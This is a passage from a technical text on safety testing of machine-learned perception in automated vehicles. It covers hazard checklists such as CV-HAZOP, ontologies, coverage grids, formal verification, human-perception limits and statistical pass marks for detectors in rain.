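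This gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Several people worked through each one separately, wrote down what it could mean and what harm could follow, and compared their results. For example, they applied "where else", which stands for an unexpected position or direction, to the aperture of the lens. This led to a hazard in which reflections between the lenses project the aperture's outline into the picture, where the algorithm may mistake it for an object. Some combinations meant nothing to anybody, and others had several meanings. The team ended up with 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in *ERCIM News* that nine experts took part over a year. The published checklist has since grown to 1,470 entries, according to Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023).

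The checklist covers computer vision in general, so a team has to select the entries that matter for its own task. Zendel and colleagues tried this for stereo vision, which calculates distances by matching points between pictures from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 irrelevant, and could not decide on the other 106 from the test pictures alone. They then looked for the 289 relevant hazards in three widely used test collections and found 76 in KITTI, a set of road scenes, and 57 and 34 in two sets of indoor scenes. All three collections lacked many effects of the medium, the sensor and several light sources acting together. An algorithm could therefore score well on these collections without being tested on most of the relevant hazards.

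The experts also outlined the places in the pictures where a hazard occurred. All six stereo algorithms they tested had error rates there 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as in the pictures as a whole. Error rates showed no comparable increase in boxes of the same size at random positions, so the hazard itself was the likely cause. This is good evidence that the checklist entries describe real difficulties, although the algorithms matched points by fixed rules and none was a trained object detector. The experiment cannot reveal hazards missing from the checklist.

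### From a source to its effect

After applying a guide word to the brightness of a lamp, the team must still work out which road user the detector would miss. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group at Tongji University in Shanghai, built this step into their procedure in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*. They use an *ontology*, an organised vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field, their properties and their relationships. They describe every triggering condition as a chain from a source through a stage of perception to an effect. In a 2016 Tesla crash, for instance, they identify the source as a white trailer against a bright sky, the stage as the extraction of features from the image, and the effect as a missed object.

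Their ontology has three groups of sources. *Interactive entities*, such as pedestrians and vehicles, are things the car must recognise and respond to. *Disturbing entities*, such as leaves and litter, are too light to matter in a collision, and the car should ignore them. *Environmental modifications*, such as rain, dust and darkness, change the whole scene. The ontology also relates the groups to one another, which generates combinations. For example, litter can hide a pedestrian, rainwater can make the road reflect like a mirror, and a billboard can resemble a person. A second ontology divides perception into stages. For a LiDAR, the stages are sending the laser signal, travel through the air, reflection, reception and recognition. For a camera, the first stage is receiving light.

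The analyst takes a source and a stage and compares their properties one by one in a matrix, assuming the worst case each time. If the source is an obstacle on the road and the stage is reflection, the worst surface material is one that reflects almost no laser light, so the returning signal is weak. Assuming the worst case keeps the analyst from dismissing a property because its usual values are harmless. The analyst then grades each condition for its probability and for how critical the error would be, using four classes for each.

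Xing and colleagues tried the method on an automated road sweeper with one camera and two LiDARs. They derived 87 conditions from seven sources and tested 20 of them on a campus road. Fifteen changed the vehicle's behaviour. Two led to near-collisions in which the safety driver had to intervene, six led to risky behaviour near pedestrians, and five made the vehicle hesitate. The remaining two caused unintended behaviour without a hazard. When leaves covered part of the camera, the sweeper kept driving. Its LiDAR misidentified a pedestrian as a stationary obstacle, so the sweeper tried to steer around the person instead of stopping.

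Fifteen of the 20 conditions had an effect, which is a high yield for a few days' work on paper and a field test. But we can't infer from this how many of the other 67 would have, because the team chose the 20 as typical examples, not at random.

### Noise factors in a grid

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) begin with the camera instead of the scene. They build on an earlier list of 30 *noise factors*, influences that can degrade a camera's output, which fall into five groups: differences between manufactured pieces, changes over time, use, environment, and interaction with other systems. They keep the factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels, because these affect what the detector receives. Their table has 22 factors, each with two or three states. A lens scratch, for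 example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The table also records which factors tend to occur together, such as scratches and obstructions.

The next step uses *situation coverage*, a measure of how many of the situations in a defined set a team has dealt with. The researchers combine the states within each group and remove impossible combinations, which leaves grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, 252 in total. Each row becomes part of a requirement that, at 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or near it under the conditions in that row. A reviewer can then check completeness by counting the rows that have no requirement or no test. The grids also cover combinations that a list of single factors would leave out.

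The check can only find gaps inside a grid. A scratched lens is in the use grid and low light is in the environment grid, so no row contains both. Combining all five grids would produce 72 × 36 × 108 × 12 × 24 rows, or about 81 million. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave this problem of scale to future work. They also note that the underlying list omits irregular cases, such as surface reflections that produce ghost objects. Their position paper uses the consultation with sensor and safety experts to illustrate how a team would proceed.

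### Looking for confetti

We can compare the three procedures by asking whether they would have led a team to the confetti at the street festival. In CV-HAZOP, the air between the pedestrian and the camera is the medium. It has five parameters: transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture (from differences in density), wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. Pairing each parameter with each of the 17 guide words gives 85 combinations. The five combinations below are illustrations, and the published checklist may word them differently.

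| Parameter | Guide word | Possible meaning | Condition on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Less | The air dims light more than expected | Fog hides a pedestrian 40 metres ahead |
| Spectrum | Other than | The air absorbs different colours than expected | Red smoke from a flare makes a red coat hard to distinguish |
| Texture | Temporal aperiodic | The density of the air fluctuates irregularly | Heat shimmer over hot asphalt distorts a pedestrian's legs |
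| Particles | More | The air contains more particles than expected | A lorry raises a cloud of dust |
| Particles | Other than | The air contains something other than the usual drops or dust | Solid, opaque pieces hide parts of a pedestrian |

The last row includes confetti, but only as one possibility. The team might write down "confetti", or it might write "leaves", "ash" or "insects" and stop there. The entry also doesn't specify the size and colour of the pieces, how densely they fly, how long the cloud lasts or what the pedestrian is wearing. A tester would have to decide all of this to build the scene.

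In the Tongji ontology, confetti would be a disturbing entity, probably under the heading of floating objects. The ontology links it to a pedestrian through the relationship of hiding, so the method leads directly to "a pedestrian behind floating objects". This is closer to a real triggering condition because it includes the person the detector could miss, but the analyst still has to choose the examples. For the road sweeper, which is more likely than most vehicles to meet confetti, Xing and colleagues chose leaves and litter from this group. None of their 20 field tests had anything flying between the sensor and a pedestrian.

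The grid would not have led a reviewer to consider something in the air, even if they had found a test for all 252 rows. Its environmental factors are sensor saturation, extreme temperature and low light. The nearest match is "obstructions", which is listed under use and has a low and a high state.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it yields | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-HAZOP | A year's work by nine experts to create; a smaller team to select entries | 947 entries in the first version, each with a meaning, consequences and hazards | Amounts, frequencies and most combinations |
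| Tongji ontology | A vocabulary of road objects and knowledge of how each sensor works | 87 conditions for one vehicle, each linked to a sensor and a stage | Objects outside the vocabulary; amounts |
| Noise factors with situation coverage | Sensor and safety experts; states and dependencies for every factor | 252 situations that can be tied to requirements | Most disturbances in the scene, irregular cases and combinations across groups |

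Even when an entry covers confetti, a team can go wrong by treating the entry as a single test. There are about 10^739,811 possible grey pictures of 640 × 480 pixels, so Zendel and colleagues would like to divide pictures into classes and test one representative of each. They acknowledge that such classes are hard to define, but still suggest leaving out test data that contain only hazards already covered. A team that has photographed blown leaves could follow this advice, tick off "solid pieces in the air" and never test confetti. That would be risky, because Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise can fail to help against another that looks much like it. It is therefore better to test several kinds of pieces for a general entry.

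### Too many combinations

Combinations of conditions multiply quickly. Suppose a team describes its scenes with 20 factors, such as rain, height of the sun and colour of clothing, and allows five levels for each:

number of cases = 5^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^13

At one simulated case per second, running them all would take about three million years. *Pairwise testing* reduces the task by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in at least one test. Twenty factors form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values:

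number of value pairs = 190 × 25 = 4,750

Each test sets all 20 factors, so it covers 190 of these pairs at once. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 25 tests, and in practice somewhat more because some pairs inevitably appear in more than one test.

The saving depends on the assumption that one value or two values together are enough to cause any failure that matters. Suppose a detector misses a pale coat only when confetti and low sun occur together. Three tests could cover every pair of these values without revealing the failure: a pale coat in confetti without low sun, a pale coat in low sun without confetti, and a dark coat in both. There are 142,500 combinations of three values, and 50 tests can cover at most 57,000 of them, or 40%.

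Pairwise testing also assumes that the levels are well chosen and that one example of a combination represents the others. The second assumption is doubtful for a learned detector, which may find one person in a pale coat and miss another. Testing combinations of the 20 factors also won't expose a failure that depends on a factor missing from the list.

Testers often begin with a single condition. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* adds one condition at a time to a simple scenario, which makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. This is a reasonable first round of testing, but it cannot reveal a failure that requires two conditions together.

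### Vague entries and a changing road

Some entries look more precise than they are. The same analysis defines heavy rain as more than 7.6 millimetres per hour, but that amount of water can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones, and wind can drive it into the lens or past it. A film of water can also stay on the lens after the rain stops. Two tests of "heavy rain" can therefore give a detector very different images. In the published extract, the entry concerns longer braking distances on wet asphalt, and there is no reason to expect a limit that matters for tyres to also mark the point at which a camera starts to miss pedestrians.

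The Tongji ontology goes further by recording the density and particle size of rain and by treating drops on the sensor as a separate condition. But Xing and colleagues list quantification among their unsolved problems. To turn a description into a scene, testers need a measure suited to the sensor and the weakness in question, and experiments that relate the measure to errors. A more detailed list also brings back the problem of having too many conditions to test, because five drop sizes, five wind angles and five thicknesses of water film turn one entry into 125.

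The conditions also change. A list from 2010 would probably not have included rented electric scooters lying across a pavement. A manufacturer that expands into another country will encounter different vehicles, clothing and street furniture, and a new lens coating may create a new kind of glare. General entries stay relevant longer than specific ones. "An object with a shape other than expected" covers the scooter, but a tester reading it would have no particular reason to photograph one.

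Zendel and colleagues promised an exhaustive checklist but wrote that they did not consider it final. They planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use. The growth from 947 to 1,470 entries suggests that the first version was incomplete, although some new entries may divide old ones more finely. In his dissertation, Zendel writes that test data can never fully match the open world. Judging how much a list still lacks requires statistical estimates.

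### The case for making a list anyway

Defenders of structured lists can accept all this and still argue that no other method finds so many hazards with so little effort. Nine experts spent a year on CV-HAZOP, but anyone can now use the list for free, and selecting entries from it takes far less work than writing a new one. The Tongji group needed only seven sources and 20 field tests to find eight conditions that led to near-collisions or risky behaviour. Waiting for the sweeper to meet those conditions by chance would have taken much longer and put people at risk.

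A list also makes gaps in a test collection visible. The stereo study showed that KITTI contained only 76 of 289 relevant hazards, which users could not have learned from an algorithm's score. Each missing entry describes, at least roughly, a picture that someone should take. Zendel used the checklist in this way to help build WildDash, a collection of road scenes from around the world chosen for the hazards they contain. Testers can compare a model's results with and without each hazard to see which hazards lower its performance most. For the second version, his team trained image classifiers to recognise some hazards, including overexposure and objects hidden behind others. This reduced the effort of finding suitable frames for those hazards to about a tenth.

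However, neither Zendel and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues compared their results with a list that experienced engineers had written without the method. So although we know that these procedures find real hazards, we don't know how many of them an ordinary discussion would have missed.

### How mature the methods are

*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) reports that the success of a HAZOP depends greatly on the analyst's ability and on how the team works together, and that the number of deviations can become unmanageable. It also finds no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* criticizes the HAZOP standard for having no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. The ten guide words added in CV-HAZOP partly fill this gap for vision. *Safety Assessment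 for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, also adapts HAZOP to perception, but demonstrates the adaptation with only a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

Recent authors do not claim to have solved the problem. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, states that no mature method exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. Wan has some interest in finding this gap, because the thesis proposes another ontology to fill it, but other researchers are similarly cautious about their own methods. Xing and colleagues still lack a reliable way to decide which of their conditions are worth testing, and Shahbeigi and colleagues call their framework an initial step.

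There is no agreement on when a list is long enough either. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes adequate coverage as an active area of research and cites earlier work showing a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed statistically and the number that computers can run. It mentions coverage of situations and combinations as manageable substitutes. Other teams look for conditions in recorded data or in simulation. The framework in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), for example, records a scene layout as a newly discovered scenario when it makes a simulated vehicle break its safety limits.

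An assessor therefore cannot accept a list just because the team followed a published method. The assessor has to check who took part, when the team last revised the list and which entries it rejected. Rejected entries are easy to overlook, although they were the majority in the stereo study. If a team developing a city car marks "solid pieces in the air" as not applicable, none of the tests based on its list will include confetti.

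## Setting a pass mark and testing the listed conditions

Once a team has put rain on its list, it must decide how well the detector has to work in rain. The pass mark must specify how strong a disturbance the detector must withstand and how many errors it may make. Researchers have proposed three kinds of pass mark. A limit on pixel change or one based on human eyesight mainly defines how strong the disturbance may be, whereas a target derived from the risk of the whole vehicle defines how often errors may occur.

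### A limit on pixel change

A picture with d pixel values is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and a disturbance turns it into another list, x′. A *norm* expresses the size of the change as a single number. Two are common:

L∞ norm = the largest of |x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′_d − x_d|

L2 norm = √[(x′₁ − x₁)² + … + (x′_d − x_d)²]

The *norm ball* of radius ε around x contains every picture whose distance from x is at most ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the L∞ ball contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from its value in x by more than 8, a change people barely notice. To pass, the network must give the same answer for every picture in the ball.

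Testers can't try them all, since even 100 pixel values have up to 17^100 variants in this ball. *Formal verification* covers them all with a mathematical proof. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, state the condition for a classifier. Here f_c is the score of the class that the network assigns to the original picture, and f_j is the score of any other class:

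minimum over all x′ in the ball of [f_c(x′) − f_j(x′)] > 0, for every j ≠ c

Computing the exact minimum takes too long for large networks, so verifiers compute a lower bound instead. The simplest way is to carry intervals through the network. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, their difference lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the next layer works with that interval. If the whole interval for f_c − f_j is above zero at the output, the proof is complete. The intervals tend to become wider than necessary from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to prove something true. Better tools use tighter bounds and split the problem into smaller cases.

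Such a proof is stronger than any test because it rules out every harmful change in the ball, including attacks nobody has invented. But it applies to one network and one picture at a time, and in practice only to small networks or small changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for networks that classify the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. One network trained for changes of 2 steps classified 83.5% of the clean pictures correctly, and the competition's winning tool certified 66.0%. For a network trained for 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The competition also includes an object detector, but it accepts pictures of only 52 × 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one.

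*ROSAR* (2024), a study of object detection in sonar images, judged verification of full-size detectors infeasible in most cases. It instead used attacks, which search for a harmful change but cannot prove that none exists. *VerifIoU* (2024) developed a proof method for a detector that draws a box around a runway. It left for later work the common YOLO detectors and the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes. It also left open at what distance the box should be stable, a question about the pass mark that cannot be settled by proof.

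### Why rain does not fit inside the ball

The norm ball would be unsuitable for rain even with faster computers. Suppose a white piece of confetti in front of a dark coat raises a pixel value from 30 to 230. An L∞ ball that includes this change needs a radius of 200 steps. The same ball includes a picture in which grey road, with a value of 110, replaces the whole coat, because each pixel changes by only 80 steps. A detector that gave the same answer throughout the ball would therefore have to report a pedestrian on an empty crossing. Heavy rain causes the same problem because its drops and streaks change many pixels by large amounts.

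The L2 norm has the same problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two altered versions of a photograph of a tennis ball. One has an L2 distance of 24.3 from the original and looks almost identical to it. The other is closer, at 23.2, but the tennis ball is gone. Passing a test in one norm also doesn't guarantee much in another. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) reports work in which defences against attacks measured in one norm were ineffective against attacks measured in another.

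Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, nevertheless use small worst-case pixel changes to judge safety. They argue that dust, lens flare, poor light and rain all produce noise that could happen to act like an attack, so the failure rate under attack is an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary bad conditions. Estimating the failure rate under attack also takes far fewer pictures than the 10 million or more that they say safety standards would require for every software change. None of the ResNet configurations they tested came close to those standards. Their argument holds for noise no larger than the pixel changes they allow, because accidental noise can't cause more errors than the worst noise of the same size, although an attack only approximates the worst noise. Heavy rain exceeds that size, so the failure rate in heavy rain could be high even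 if the failure rate under attack is low.

Mohapatra and colleagues avoid the ball by describing a disturbance with a formula. A change in brightness b and contrast c turns a pixel value x between 0 and 1 into

x′ = (1 + c) × x + b, cut off at 0 and 1

They put this formula in front of the network as extra layers, so the verifier only has to cover the possible values of b and c. On small pictures, including German traffic signs, this certified a range of changes 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the range certified by converting the same changes into a norm ball. A proof is useful even when there is only one parameter, since a network that passes at rotations of 30° and 30.00009° could still fail in between. *DeepCert* (2021) also uses an existing verifier for changes that are meaningful in context.

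But the method needs a formula, and rain on a lens has no simple one. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes this as the main obstacle to extending such defences to real disturbances. One remedy is to train a second network to generate disturbed pictures and then verify both networks together. Ladner and colleagues include such a benchmark, called "real-world distribution shifts", but the shift is a slant applied to handwritten digits. Another benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Even with a good rain generator, a proof would cover only the pictures the generator can produce, and testers would still have to show that real rain looks like those pictures.

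Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* that robustness to small pixel changes is easy to state mathematically, but it is not easy to state the requirement that matters, which is detecting everything that affects how the car should drive. So verification can be useful against faint noise and deliberate attacks, but it doesn't give a pass mark for rain.

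### What people can still see

Light rain changes a driver's view by far more than the usual norm balls allow, but the driver still recognises the car ahead. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, therefore proposed that a detector should withstand any change that leaves human perception unaffected. They added random noise to a street photograph, at a strength that a model of human eyesight rated as invisible. The detector YOLOv4 then labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed before. One picture is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, but it shows that noise invisible to people can alter a detector's output.

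*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a measured limit. The researchers started with the CV-HAZOP checklist and kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that they could represent by changing a single picture. They used these entries to choose eight artificial alterations: colour shifts, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

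The setting of an alteration is a poor measure of its strength. Brightening helps in a dark picture, for example, but hides objects in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the effect on each picture:

visual change = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) is an established estimate of how good an altered picture looks to people. It equals 1 when the altered picture looks as good as the original. Changes that are invisible or improve the picture count as zero change.

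About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each picture as briefly as the observers in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment did, then chose between "car" and "not car". For each alteration, five people judged each of 1,000 altered pictures and five judged each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pictures by visual change and looked for the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. This limit was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter.

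Up to this limit, a network's accuracy must not fall. The network must also keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, for as long as people do. Testers can check this second requirement without labelling any pictures.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met either requirement with 95% confidence. This partly reflects how strict the test is. A network passes only if its estimated loss of accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. In Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so it failed with a sum of about 1.45. A network with no true loss would fail about 19 times in 20, because it would pass only if its estimate happened to be well below zero. It is reasonable to require proof that a network is reliable, but the rule must tolerate a small loss to be usable.

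The tests also revealed weaknesses that standard benchmarks had missed. ImageNet-C covers a narrower range of frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise than people can tolerate. On its counterpart for CIFAR-10, a network called RLAT ranked first of seven for JPEG compression. Over the full range that people tolerate, its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 94.4%, and it ranked fifth.

The method also omits much of what a car needs. Participants recognised cars in photographs, and the team left object detection for future work. The researchers excluded checklist entries about time, so the tests don't cover disturbances that flicker or last for two seconds. They sampled the settings of each alteration uniformly, as if strong frost were as common as light frost. The limits apply only to pictures similar to those tested. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the smaller CIFAR-10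 pictures. VIF suits changes such as noise, blur and dimming, but probably not confetti, which replaces parts of the picture.

Human eyesight also has no fixed relationship to harm. Beyond the human limit, the method requires nothing of the detector, although the pedestrian is still there and a radar might find her. Below the limit, it allows no loss of accuracy, even one that would not change how the car drives.

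### A target derived from the vehicle's risk

ISO 21448 starts from the risk of the whole vehicle. The manufacturer sets an *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk it considers reasonable, and can use it to derive a *performance target*, a measurable limit for one component. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, point out that the standard uses the term "performance target" without defining it.

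Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer accepts one rear-end collision from needless emergency braking in 10 million hours of driving. One needless braking in 100 leads to a collision, and one false object in 1,000 gets past the tracking software and makes the car brake. The detector may then report

10⁻⁷ collisions per hour ÷ (10⁻² × 10⁻³) = 10⁻² false objects per hour

or one false object in 100 hours. On a wet road the driver behind needs longer to stop, so perhaps one needless braking in 20 leads to a collision. The detector may then report only one false object in 500 hours. A target can therefore be too lenient in exactly the conditions that matter if the manufacturer derives it from figures for dry roads.

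Missed objects need a separate calculation, and every factor in it needs evidence. But this pass mark is the only one of the three that links errors to harm. It also doesn't require a formula for confetti, because a false object counts regardless of its cause. The human limit can still help testers decide how strong an artificial disturbance should be.

### A threshold moved from clear weather into rain

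Patel and Jung investigated whether a detector that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another. They set limits in advance and recorded them with a date, rather than deriving the target from a vehicle's risk. Their detector, which finds cars in LiDAR point clouds, is an *ensemble* of four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting points. They trained one ensemble on KITTI and another on nuScenes, a larger collection of recorded drives. An ensemble reports a car only if at least three of its four networks find it.

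The networks' disagreement provides a measure of uncertainty. A *spatial indicator* rises when their boxes overlap less, and an *existence indicator* rises when they are less confident that there is an object at all. The system rejects every detection whose indicator exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner. Patel and Jung judged a threshold by its *false acceptance proportion*:

false acceptance proportion = average over all frames of (wrong accepted detections ÷ all accepted detections)

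A detection is wrong if its box doesn't overlap enough with a labelled car. A frame without accepted detections counts as zero. The target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Patel and Jung also used limits of 5% and 10% to explore the method, but these were not performance targets.

They chose each threshold on data from one condition, using a statistical method called Learn then Test. It tries candidate thresholds from the strictest upwards and keeps the last one before the first failure. This keeps the false acceptance proportion within the limit with a probability of at least 95%, provided that the data are independent and that later data come from the same distribution. Patel and Jung then deliberately broke the second assumption. They applied the threshold unchanged in another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there. There are three possible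 outcomes:

- The target is *applicable* if the whole interval lies within the limit.
- It is *not applicable* if the whole interval lies above the limit.
- It is *not determined* if the interval includes values on both sides.

If the limit is 1%, an interval from 0.3% to 0.8% passes and one from 1.4% to 2.6% fails. An interval from 0.6% to 1.5% means the testers need more data or the true value is close to the limit.

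The study transferred thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections with their separately trained detectors. The last transfer served as a control because it changed the sensor, the place and the detector together. The table shows four transfers in which the target was not applicable at the 10% limit when Patel and Jung counted frames as independent. The separation score (AUROC) measures how well the indicator distinguishes wrong detections from correct ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

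| Threshold moved | Indicator | Separation score | Share of wrong detections before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

In rain, the separation score did not fall, but the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17. An engineer who monitored only the separation score would have concluded that rain made no difference. The score does not depend on what share of all detections are wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 60% of correct detections and 16% of wrong ones in both kinds of weather. In clear weather, 67 of 100 detections are correct and 33 are wrong, so the threshold accepts about 40 correct and 5 wrong, and 12% of the accepted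 detections are wrong. In rain, 58 are correct and 42 are wrong, so it accepts about 35 correct and 7 wrong, and 16% of the accepted detections are wrong.

These invented acceptance rates come close to what Patel and Jung measured when they pooled all accepted detections, a rise from 12% to 17%. The average over frames rose more steeply because the wrong detections were also spread differently across the frames. The indicator had shifted between the two collections. The same threshold accepted about 8% of the wrong detections on nuScenes but about 25% on KITTI, although the separation was better there.

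Every transfer between clear weather and rain was applicable at the 1% target, but the transferred thresholds that met the target kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Because a frame without accepted detections counts as zero, a system that rejected every car would meet the target. On nuScenes, the ensemble had found only 40% of the labelled cars before any rejection, so keeping 29% of those would leave the planner with about one car in nine. Thresholds chosen in the same condition did little better, keeping a median of at most 33%, so the transfer is not the main cause of the losses. Patel and Jung conclude that the target needs to be paired with a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner.

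These detectors are also weaker than a product would be, partly because the team trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the usual time. The percentages therefore don't predict how another detector would perform. But in any detector, a fixed threshold will let through a larger share of errors if wrong detections become more common and nothing else changes.

### Frames and recorded sequences

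These failures, the rise from 0.09 to 0.17, and the 29% all come from an analysis that treats every frame as an independent observation. But a nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and has a labelled frame every half second, so a detector that mistakes a wet hedge for a car may repeat the error in many of the scene's 40 or so frames. The analysis would count these as separate errors, although they all involve the same hedge. Similarly, 40 correct frames of the same parked car provide little more evidence than one.

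The error probability calculation assumes independence, so only counting whole recorded sequences is sound here. Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with one value per sequence. Counting frames had given a clear answer, applicable or not applicable, in 168 of 240 cases. Counting sequences gave a clear answer in only five cases, all of them applicable, on nuScenes and at the 10% limit. None of the data could show that a detector met a 1% target.

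The frame counts still describe what happened in these recordings. When Patel and Jung kept each sequence entirely in either the selection data or the test data but continued to count frames, the main failures appeared again, so nearly identical frames in both sets don't explain them. But these recordings aren't enough to estimate how likely the failures are in other rain. Even counting whole sequences may overstate the number of independent samples, since several nuScenes scenes can come from one drive on one day.

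### How many recordings a pass requires

Testers can calculate the minimum number of independent units before they record anything. Suppose a unit counts as failed if it contains an error, and the true failure rate is α, just too high to pass. The probability that one unit is free of errors is 1 − α, and the probability that n independent units all are is (1 − α)^n. To keep the risk of passing such a detector at or below δ, testers need

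(1 − α)^n ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

This is the *zero-failure bound*. For a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%,

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1

so choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent units without an error. Patel and Jung test the chosen threshold more strictly, allowing an error probability of 2.5% on each side of the interval. This requires 368 further units, because the test must not reuse the selection data. The total is 667 for each condition.

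The nuScenes validation data contain 24 rain scenes in daylight, which leaves 9 to 12 each for selection and testing. This is far too few scenes, even though the number of frames seems sufficient (392 and 414 in one of the splits). Solving the formula for α shows that even 12 scenes without error would support a limit of only about 22% at the selection stage and 26% at the test stage.

The bound of 299 units is a minimum that applies only if no unit fails. By the same binomial reasoning, testers who find one failure need 473. A stricter target raises the number proportionally, so a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free units just to choose a threshold. Requiring more certainty has a smaller effect: if a safety argument relies on 20 conditions at once, dividing the 5% error probability among them raises the test stage from 368 units to 666.

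At 20 seconds each, 667 rain scenes would fill less than four hours. Finding 667 separate occasions is the expensive part, because scenes from one shower on one road are too similar to count separately. Testers can seek out rain more often than customers will encounter it, because the test measures performance in rain, not the average over all driving. Adding artificial rain to 667 dry recordings would be cheaper, but only the roads would vary, because all the rain would come from the same simulation.

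If the target is not applicable in rain, Patel and Jung suggest choosing either a separate threshold for rain, which requires a reliable rain signal in the car, or a common threshold that passes in every condition. The manufacturer can also restrict the ODD or add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle. If the outcome is not determined, the team has to collect more recordings and treat rain as unverified in the meantime. Reporting this outcome as a pass because no failure had been shown would be a mistake.

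### What a pass covers

A pass with enough recordings shows only, with a stated error probability, that this detector with this threshold stays within the limit in rain like the recorded rain. In nuScenes, a rain scene is one whose written description contains the word "rain". The label doesn't give the intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road, so a pass on such scenes would apply to that mixture and could hide failures in heavy rain. The clear scenes also differ from the rain scenes in location and traffic, so a measured difference in performance doesn't prove that rain caused it.

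A pass does not show how the detector performs in a condition that is not on the list. Confetti in dry weather would probably count as clear weather, because no other label fits it. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that confetti is in the air during one minute in 100,000. If every detection the system accepted in those minutes were wrong, the false acceptance proportion for clear weather would rise by at most 0.001 percentage points. The detector would still meet its 1% target, and 667 recordings of clear weather would almost certainly contain no confetti.

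## Searching for conditions nobody listed

Testers can look for missed pedestrians without first thinking of every condition, such as confetti, that might cause them. They need many varied inputs and a rule for recognising a failure whatever its cause. The inputs can come from a simulator, altered copies of recorded pictures, a language model or ordinary drives, and the choice of source limits what the testers can find. When a failure turns up, somebody still has to work out which condition caused it.

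### Letting a program look for failures

In *falsification*, testers express a requirement as a number that turns negative when the system breaks it, for example

margin = distance to the pedestrian when the car stops − smallest acceptable distance

An optimiser then varies the rain, speeds and positions in a simulator to push the margin below zero. One negative margin refutes the claim that the car always stops in time, but the optimiser may produce it with rain heavier than any city has ever had. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable failure instead. Engineers had used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system before *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to road vehicles.

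Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied the method to LiDAR perception. They tested a detector together with a tracker, which links detections over time, and a predictor, which estimates where each vehicle will go. The search runs in a loop:

1. The program loads a recorded scene of 20 seconds and resets the perception system.
2. It chooses a rain rate and a random seed, a number that fixes which laser points the simulated rain removes, shifts or reflects at this moment.
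3. The perception system processes the altered point cloud, and the program compares the result with the labels.
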